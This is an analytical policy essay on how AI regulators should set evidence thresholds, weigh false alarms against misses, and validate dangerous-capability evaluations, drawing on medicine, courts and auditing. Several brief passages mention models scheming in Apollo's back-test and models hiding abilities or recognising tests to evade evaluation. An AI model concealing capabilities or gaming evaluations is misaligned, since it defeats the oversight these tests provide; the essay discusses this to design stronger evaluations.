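Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of an AI-assisted outbreak each year and another gives 3%. In every year without an outbreak, the first scores slightly better, and a forecaster who said zero would score best. The evidence would favour the first forecaster over the second by ten to one only after 84 years without an outbreak.

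Researchers can instead score forecasters on related questions that can be answered sooner, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial of novices. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, so a regulator would have good reason to trust them less about the next trial. But skill at forecasting laboratory trials may not carry over to terrorism, where forecasters rarely find out whether they were right. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no earlier data to calibrate against.

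## How should the costs of the two errors set the threshold?

A regulator that knew the exact probability that a model was dangerous would still have to decide how high that probability must be before acting. The threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a miss. If a false alarm would do little harm and a miss would be disastrous, a small chance of danger justifies acting.

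### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the regulator can either release a model or hold it back until the developer fixes the problem. The model is dangerous with probability *p*. The cost of a false positive, C_FP, is the total loss from holding back a harmless model, including the developer's lost revenue and the benefits users miss. The cost of a false negative, C_FN, is the harm that holding back a dangerous model would have prevented.

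On average, holding the model back costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and releasing it costs *p* × C_FN. Holding it back is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back a harmless model costs $50 million and releasing a dangerous one does $1 billion of harm on average. A miss then costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the regulator should hold back any model with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being dangerous, even one that is 95% likely to be harmless. The threshold would be 50% if the two errors cost the same, and about 0.1% if a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

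C_FN should include only harm that the regulator can prevent. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, nine tenths of the harm might happen anyway. C_FN would then fall to $100 million and the threshold would rise to 33%. In the earlier example of 200 models, a flagged model had a 32% chance of being dangerous, so a flag would no longer quite justify holding the model back.

### The same rule in medicine and the courts

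Doctors often have to decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives it as the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one, which is the same formula with different labels.

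The threshold can vary widely even for a single disease. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors considered hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, the doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of about 80%. For unstable patients it was 3.4%, which means the doctors treated a missed case as 28 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A stable patient can usually wait for another test, so a mistaken decision not to treat does less harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* similarly contrasts malaria treatment with chemotherapy. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they give chemotherapy.

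Criminal courts weigh the errors the other way. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91%. That is one way to read "beyond reasonable doubt", although judges generally refuse to give the phrase a number. The civil standard of "more likely than not" implies that the two errors are equally bad.

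A law that makes the government prove in a civil case that a model *is* dangerous sets the threshold at 50%, whatever the errors cost. Congress could fix this by changing what the government has to prove. For example, the government might have to show that, more likely than not, the model's chance of being dangerous exceeds 5%.

### How accurate the test must be

A test result multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio. The regulator should hold a model back when the odds after the test exceed C_FP/C_FN, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

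$$K = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where *p* is now the probability of danger before the test. K also has a plain meaning. It is the expected cost of holding back every model divided by the expected cost of releasing every model. A regulator with no test should release everything if K is above 1 and hold everything back if K is below 1.

The test should decide the matter only if a flag is strong enough to justify holding a model back and a pass is strong enough to justify releasing it:

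$$\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} < K \le \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a pass, and the right side is that of a flag. In the example of 200 models, where 5% are dangerous and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, these ratios are 0.11 and 9. The table shows the total cost of three policies, counting each false alarm as 1.

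| Cost of a miss | K | Release all 200 | Hold back all 200 | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 | 190 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 10,000 | 190 | 1,019 |

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a regulator without the test does almost equally badly by releasing everything or holding everything back. Following the test cuts the cost of its errors by about four fifths.

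If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the one dangerous model the test misses does more harm than 190 false alarms. A model that passes still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, six times the 0.1% threshold, so a pass doesn't justify release without precautions. With the same specificity, the test's sensitivity would have to exceed 98.3% for a pass to justify such a release. Showing this would require testing about 175 dangerous models without a miss, by the previous section's bound for clean records, and nobody has that many to test.

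If holding back a harmless model is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, a flag is too weak to act on. Acting on flags would catch nine of the ten dangerous models but hold back 19 harmless ones, so the regulator does better to release all 200 models. To justify acting on a flag, the test would need a specificity of about 95.3%.

A law that only required evaluations to be "90% accurate" would treat these three cases alike, because this test classifies 180 of the 200 models correctly in each. The law should require high sensitivity when misses would do serious harm, and high specificity when false alarms would.

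### Cheaper actions need weaker tests

K compares the cost of an action when the model is harmless with the harm the action prevents when the model is dangerous, so the regulator can change K by choosing a different action. The figures below are again invented, and are based on the assumptions that 5% of models are dangerous and that a dangerous model does $1 billion of harm on average.

| Action | Cost if the model is harmless | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Threshold | K |
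|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a report | $0.1 million | $50 million | 0.2% | 0.038 |
| Require safeguards | $10 million | $500 million | 2% | 0.38 |
| Hold back until fixed | $50 million | $1 billion | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| Ban permanently | $2 billion | $1 billion | 67% | 38 |

The regulator should follow the example test's result when K is between 0.11 and 9, so the test is good enough for deciding which models need safeguards and which to hold back. A permanent ban would need a flag with a likelihood ratio of at least 38, about four times as strong as the example test's flag. A report burdens developers so little that the regulator should require one from every developer, even those whose models pass. These figures therefore support laws that impose paperwork on every developer above a compute threshold before anyone has run an evaluation.

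A mistaken action does less harm if the regulator can undo it. If a follow-up test clears most harmless models after a month, for example, a planned three-month delay costs their developers only about a third as much, and K falls by about two thirds. Mistakenly allowing a release does more harm when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't recall it.

A regulator should judge each stronger action by what it adds to the weaker ones, because their effects overlap. Once safeguards have prevented half the harm, holding the model back prevents only another $500 million of harm, at an extra cost of $40 million. K for this extra step is 1.5 instead of 0.95.

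### When people disagree about the costs

People can set very different thresholds for the same decision, such as whether to treat tuberculosis. In the research that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2–3%, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of having the disease was below 20–50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that a missed case is 39 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while a threshold of 25% implies that it is only three times as bad.

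De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In a small Rwandan study, accounting for cost and regret raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but a larger study in South Asia found no such rise. An official deciding whether to block an AI model could have the same bias, because the developer of a harmless model will complain loudly if it is blocked, while nobody yet knows whom a dangerous model would harm.

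*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that, despite several attempts, doctors have no agreed method for setting these thresholds. The review also notes that the threshold depends on how individual doctors and patients weigh each risk. An AI regulator is unlikely to find a method that everyone accepts either, but it may not need one. The regulator should follow the example test whenever a miss is between about 2 and 171 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who put the figure at 5 and people who put it at 100 should agree to follow it.

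Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a way to check this in 2006. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, they calculate a test's net benefit, which counts correct flags and subtracts false alarms at a rate that depends on the threshold:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

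Here *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold probability. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each false alarm offsets a quarter of the benefit of a correct flag.

For the 200 models, when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit of the test is 9/200 − 19/200 × 1/20, or 0.040. This is as good as catching eight of the ten dangerous models with no false alarms. Holding back every model has a net benefit of 0.0025, and releasing every model has a net benefit of zero by definition. When the two errors are equally bad, the test's net benefit is −0.05, so using it is worse than releasing every model untested.

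A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a range of 5% to 30%, chosen in advance. A 5% threshold suits someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% threshold suits someone who thinks it is 2.3 times as bad. The paper's model had a higher net benefit than referring everyone or no one over most of that range. A regulator could publish the same kind of curve for an AI evaluation, and each side could look up the result at its own threshold.

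The base rate of dangerous models matters in the same way as the costs of the errors. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act on the example test's result when between 0.55% and 31% of models are dangerous. It can therefore follow the test even if it knows only that the share is between 1% and 20%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a pass would justify release only if fewer than 0.9% of models were dangerous, so the regulator would need a much more precise estimate of the base rate.

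### Who pays for each mistake

A developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm, but a miss mainly harms other people. Suppose a dangerous release would cause $1 billion in harm, of which the developer would have to pay only $50 million. If holding back a safe model would also cost it $50 million, its own threshold is 50%, compared with 4.8% when all the harm is counted. An honest and careful developer can therefore set the threshold too high if it counts only the costs it expects to pay.

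An official might make the opposite mistake by undercounting the cost of false alarms. People will blame the official for an attack, but hardly anyone will notice that a medical discovery came a year late because a useful model was unavailable. If the official counts only a tenth of the cost of false alarms, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%.

The formula adds up costs no matter who bears them. A legislature may reasonably give more weight to people who never agreed to the risk than to shareholders who did. Doubling the weight on harm to the public, for example, would lower the threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%. Choosing these weights is a political judgment, which is a good reason not to leave it to the companies or to the people who write the evaluations.

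### Two thresholds with testing in between

A regulator can also ask for more evidence before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option by replacing the single threshold with two. A test can change a doctor's decision only if the probability of disease is between them. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, because even a positive result wouldn't make the disease probable enough to treat. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease would still be probable enough to treat after a negative result.

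Suppose a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, which makes the single threshold 17%. For a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the lower threshold is 2.2% and the upper one is 64%. A model that passes the first test has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator can release it. A model that fails has a 32% chance and needs a second test. If the two tests' errors are independent, there are about two misses and two false alarms among the 200 models, compared with one miss and 19 false alarms using the first test alone. The total cost falls from 24 times the cost of a false alarm to about 11 times.

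When a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, however, the second test is a waste of money, because the regulator should hold back a model that fails the first test whatever the second result. Even if the model passes the second test, it is only back at its original 5% chance of being dangerous, which is still just above the 4.8% threshold.

The testing zone also shrinks when tests are expensive or slow. In the example where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the zone runs from 4.3% to 57% if the expense and delay of each test are a tenth as bad as a false alarm.

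Medical panels sometimes set both thresholds before they choose a test. *Application of GRADE* describes a panel on cow's milk allergy that asked its members how sure they would want to be before treating the allergy or ruling it out. Their answers affect how accurate a test has to be. An AI regulator would do well to set its thresholds first too, because if it saw the error rates beforehand, it could choose thresholds that suit the test it already has.

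Even if the regulator knows where on the scale danger begins, measurement error can put a model on the wrong side. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, study the same problem in factories, where a company approves a production process if a quality score from a small sample is high enough. With a large enough sample, a process whose true quality is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. Jiang and Yang therefore add a safety margin equal to the standard error multiplied by a number that depends on the costs of the two errors.

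Suppose a true score of 80 on a virology evaluation marks the start of danger, and the standard error is 3 points. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the margin should be 1.67 standard errors, so the regulator should allow the release only of models that score below 75. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the margin rises to 3.09 standard errors and the limit falls to about 71. If the two errors are equally bad, no margin is needed. Quadrupling the number of independent questions would halve the margin, which gives a developer near the limit a reason to pay for a longer test. The calculation accounts only for measurement error, not for the possibility that danger starts at a score other than 80.

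### Thresholds in dollars and deaths

All of these calculations treat models as either dangerous or harmless, although danger comes in degrees. Some researchers would instead limit a model's expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a threshold might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

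Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

British safety regulation also uses two thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues discuss for AI. As a guideline, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The response in this middle zone is therefore to add safeguards, whereas in Pauker and Kassirer's it is to test further.

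Anterola and colleagues estimate the risk of cyberattacks in dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. For phishing, they assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts a year, of which 12% would succeed and do $10,000 of damage each, or $19.2 billion a year. They do the same for nine other kinds of attack and adjust the total for who has access to the model.

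| Who can use the model | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

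Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below that amount, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open access through its servers would allow. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and theirs to a year. They also chose most of the inputs themselves, and their ranges reflect only uncertainty about how much damage cybercrime does today.

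The evaluation hardly affects the result. Mythos Preview completed a full 32-step attack on a practice network in six of ten attempts. If it had completed none, the estimate for open access would still have been $49.9 billion, because most of the added harm comes from simple attacks such as phishing. That is well above the $1 billion limit, so a regulator that accepted these figures wouldn't need the test to decide to restrict access.

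Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed trigger separately. The trigger requires stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, which no model had done before 2026. They want the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough. The rule also misses many capable models, since one that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time.

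A limit on expected harm also leaves out what people lose when a regulator holds a model back. By the formula at the start of this section, a limit of $1 billion is right only if releasing the model is worth about $1 billion to everyone else. A model worth $10 billion could justify more risk, and one worth $10 million should meet a much stricter limit. Anterola and colleagues also leave out the benefit of using AI to defend against attacks, but they calculate that even if better defences cancelled all the added harm from simple attacks, about $18 billion of the harm would remain.

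They set no limit for biological weapons, where there are no outcomes to check an estimate against. But they suggest that a future trigger could apply if at least a tenth of simulated scenarios showed AI more than doubling an attacker's chance of success, with the gains coming in the practical steps that are hardest today. Choosing a tenth instead of a half means judging a miss to be worse than a false alarm.

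The main objection to such numbers comes from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but considers them hard to apply now. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have good data, which AI regulators lack. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that estimates for rare or new disasters tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. It still recommends that governments set "good, not perfect" thresholds with wide safety margins.

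Researchers haven't agreed on the numbers since. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists deciding how much risk to accept as an unsolved problem.

A wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision if they all fall on the same side of the limit. For open access, even the lowest estimate is more than 13 times the $1 billion limit. The estimates for vetted users are all below the limit, but they depend on guesses about how well vetting works. If vetting let through a little over three times as many attackers as Anterola and colleagues assume, their central estimate for vetted users would also exceed the limit.

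## What validity evidence should a regulator require?

Once a regulator has worked out how accurate a test must be, somebody has to show that the test is that accurate. Governments published a lot of guidance on AI evaluation in 2026, but most of it explains how to run a test, not how to show that the test predicts anything. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers neither the interpretation of results nor human uplift studies. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, introduces a voluntary draft, AI 800-2, and says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on another draft, released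 in November. In an overview of measurement science, NIST still lists as an open question whether current evaluations generalise to real-world settings.

Hiring, lending, medicine and forensic science offer precedents for most of the missing evidence. No AI law or standard yet combines these precedents, so applying them to AI is an inference.

| Evidence | What it would mean for an AI evaluation | Closest precedent |
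|---|---|---|
| Stated claim and use | Naming the capability, the users, the criterion and the action that follows | Kane's validity arguments in psychological testing |
| Reliability | Similar results in repeated runs and in a second laboratory | Educational testing and forensic science |
| Elicitation standard | A minimum effort to draw out what the model can do | None that is close |
| Human baseline | Results for people who do the same task without the model | Control groups in medical trials |
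| Blinded study | Testers judge models whose capability only the organisers know | Black-box studies of fingerprint examiners |
| Back-test | Running the evaluation on earlier models and comparing scores with later findings | Mortgage credit scores |
| Error rates with upper bounds | Both kinds of error, and how high each could plausibly be | PCAST's standard for forensic methods |
| Expiry date | A date or event after which the evidence stops counting | Yearly checks on banks' default models |

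### A claim that could turn out wrong

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform before they design it. A score that experts will weigh alongside other evidence can be less precise than one that triggers a verdict automatically. Evaluators should then describe the threat, pick the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set a threshold. The threshold should be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it, because disputes over its meaning do much less damage during the design than after the results arrive.

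Companies rarely meet this standard in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only what companies wrote, not what they do, but a regulator needs a threshold to be defined before it can validate it.

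Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would also make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, for outside experts to review. They list three for existing models:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the test task can't succeed at the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. In Apollo's back-test, some models schemed without passing the hard precursor tests, which shows why it helps to write these assumptions down.

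According to Stanford HAI's summary, the framework in *Measurement to Meaning* similarly begins with a policymaker deciding whether a claim concerns a directly measurable criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or an abstract construct, such as intelligence. The claim "this model can be used as a calculator" needs far less evidence than "this model is intelligent". A regulator should therefore write the narrowest claim that would still justify the action.

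### Repeat runs, full effort and a comparison group

Running a benchmark many times shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how the model would do on other questions. In AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself from "generalised accuracy", and ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations.

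Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 virology questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, but if they are a random sample of virology problems, its accuracy on virology problems in general could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A regulator concerned with virology in general needs that range.

A second laboratory should also repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes industry practice, reports that developers may run and score the same benchmark differently. If two competent laboratories put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold, the threshold isn't ready for legal use.

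Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, has no close precedent because job applicants usually want to score well and patients can't hide a disease from a blood test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers match the effort a realistic attacker would make. They may need a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, perhaps with extra training in the dangerous subject.

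That standard works less well for a model that might act on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators would then have to find nearly the true limit of the model's ability, and say they don't know how evaluators could show they had done so.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for uplift studies and a template for stating results. Applied to Active Site's trial, the template would produce a statement like this: among 153 novices working in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks, access to AI models multiplied the chance of completing three core tasks by 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. This result does not establish either that AI gives novices uplift or that it gives them none.

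The guidelines also recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. At 0.005, a trial would need about 540 people in each group, up from 320 at the usual level, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of Active Site's success rate. The larger trial would cost about $13.5 million at Active Site's cost per person.

The stricter level suits researchers who want to keep false discoveries out of a young field. It would be a poor rule for deciding when to act, because it reduces false alarms by allowing more misses. A regulator worried about misses should look at the upper end of the interval, which is the largest uplift the trial did not rule out.

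### Testing the testers

The most useful new evidence would be a black-box study like those of fingerprint examiners. Organisers would assemble some models that have a dangerous ability and others that don't, and testers would judge each one without knowing which was which. The organisers could create the dangerous models by giving older models extra training inside a secure facility. They should also train some of these models to hide the ability, because a model in a real evaluation might hide it.

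Suppose testers examine 20 dangerous and 20 harmless models, flagging 18 of the dangerous ones and 2 of the harmless ones. The test appears to have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but with so few models, the upper bound on each error rate is 28%. If both error rates are that high, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by about 2.5, and a pass multiplies them by 0.39.

On the invented costs in the previous section, even this worst case would justify holding back flagged models until their developers fixed them, but it would not quite justify exempting models that passed from safeguards. A permanent ban would need a flag that multiplied the odds that a model is harmful by at least 38. Even if the true sensitivity were 90%, showing that a flag was this strong would require testing about 125 harmless models with no false alarms.

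Counting versions of the same model as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence. If 60 harmless versions came from six original models, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions in the same family, they would provide about as much information as 11 independent models. If the evaluation raised no false alarms, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would then be 24%, compared with 5% for 60 independent models.

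Specially trained models may also be easier to classify than ordinary ones, just as advanced cancers are easier to detect than early ones. The study should therefore include models close to the threshold. A back-test on older commercial models would provide a separate check, but only if developers kept those models and someone had measured what people could do with them. The law could require developers to keep their old models.

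### Matching the evidence to the action

The schedule below is an inference from the costs and precedents in earlier sections, not an existing standard. Each row adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

| Action | Added evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A stated claim and use, and a record of how the developer ran the test | Require the report anyway |
| Further testing | Repeated runs with a margin of error, and a back-test showing that the evaluation ranks older models sensibly | Test every frontier model |
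| Required safeguards | An elicitation standard, a human baseline, agreement between two laboratories and an expiry date | Require basic safeguards for every frontier model while the studies run |
| Delay | A blinded study, with upper bounds on both error rates | Allow only a short delay for a named follow-up test |
| Prohibition | A study linking scores to uplift, evidence that a ban would reduce harm, and a hearing on the individual model | No ban on the strength of a score |

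The requirement to show that a ban would reduce harm comes from medical screening, where an accurate test isn't enough to justify a screening program. The hearing is modeled on *Hall v. Florida*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let an irreversible decision rest on a single score.

Companies already escalate their testing in a similar way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they consider safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for specific skills that experts think attackers lack, and may then simulate much of an attack with human participants. The forum says developers may err towards sending too many models for further assessment, because missing a danger is worse than running an extra test. It also acknowledges that the validity of benchmarks is "often under-assessed".

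An independent party has to check the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and give rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
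| 2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the whole company for years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Verify continuously, even against a company trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

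They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

These levels measure how far outsiders can trust an auditor's conclusions about a company. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran its virology test exactly as it claimed, even if the test had no predictive validity. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check that evaluations measure what they claim to and reflect real use. A regulator should require a separate finding on this, with its own evidence, so that readers don't mistake a high assurance level for evidence that the test is valid.

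### Would these demands delay protection?

Asking for evidence can be a way to avoid regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of climate policy later used similar arguments. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

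They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because AI companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

The other side includes Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should rest on a high standard of evidence about risk. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. That complaint is fair, but the argument could still be right. Gekker and colleagues describe the harm in ignoring the argument. An overly strict evaluation needlessly limits useful models, and people may then distrust the test when a real danger appears.

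The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they can do with their models. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues were concerned mainly with highly committal policy, and few people would call a reporting duty highly committal.

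This is a strong argument for reporting duties, so the schedule requires almost no validity evidence for them. But safeguards and short delays are substantive rules too, and they are much less burdensome than bans. Requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome actions handles them better than only distinguishing procedural rules from substantive ones.

Reports can also improve later tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped doctors discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. That discovery led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to compare pre-release tests with post-release monitoring in the same way, and to revise the tests when the two disagree.

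Waiting for experts to agree would take too long. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no established way of forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's practice of attaching probabilities to its conclusions and recording dissent would help an AI regulator, but it has produced only six assessments in 37 years.

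### Evidence with a short life

A validation study can be out of date before its organisers publish it. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, but the whole study took four people more than a year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI systems change too fast for traditional experiments to keep up, and that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

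A regulator can reduce the problem by validating a testing method on many models instead of revalidating it for each release. It then needs to know when the existing evidence doesn't cover a new model. One warning sign would be a score higher than any in the validation study. Others would be a new elicitation method that sharply raises scores, or evidence that models have begun to recognise the test.

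Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an audit's conclusions lapse when an important assumption stops being true. Similarly, an aviation company whose operations no longer meet the requirements must ask for a change to its certificate. AI systems change more often than airlines do, and auditors haven't agreed on how large a change should make an audit's conclusions lapse. A fixed expiry of perhaps six months would be a sensible backstop, matching the interval METR staff have suggested between laboratory trials.

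### Secret questions and public error rates

If a regulator publishes its questions, a developer can train a model to fail them without removing the danger. Keeping the questions private makes this harder. NIST has launched a programme that grades models on data they haven't seen, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

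Developers can still see the questions if testers send them to the company's own servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at the questions, keep them or train on them without permission, and suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. Neither measure stops a model from recognising the general style of an evaluation and hiding its ability. To counter this, testers need the extra training and other methods in the elicitation standard.

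Keeping a test's questions secret protects the test, but withholding its accuracy protects only the people who chose it, and a developer facing a delay couldn't tell whether the test deserved any weight. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced in August 2026 that it had finalised the framework, but didn't release the document or the testing metrics.

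Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as the answers to a virology test or a record of how a model helped someone overcome an obstacle. The randomised-trial guidelines rank studies by openness, with public sharing of data and materials coming before independent verification. That order suits most research but is wrong for results this dangerous. A laboratory with security clearance could repeat the work privately and publish only an outline of the method, the number of cases and the error rates. The developer should be able to appoint its own cleared expert to examine the unpublished material.

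The regulator will also have to replace questions that leak and, as the results of Gevers and Daelemans suggest, validate the new ones afresh.

### Who should have to prove what?

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development, and for high-risk systems those assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for AI that acts on its own. Taken literally, their rule would halt most frontier development whatever the tests found. That may be the right policy if the danger is great enough, but legislators should then debate it as a halt and not adopt it as a testing requirement.

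Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government instead, which would give developers little reason to help improve weak tests.

Hiring law and the rules of evidence suggest that whoever relies on a result should have to defend it. A regulator that uses a flag to delay a release should show that the test rarely flags harmless models. A developer that uses a pass to avoid safeguards should show that the test rarely misses dangerous ones, and that its staff made a serious effort to draw out the model's ability. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the regulator should be able to assume the worst about what it would have found. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AI audits and note that financial auditors already do something similar.

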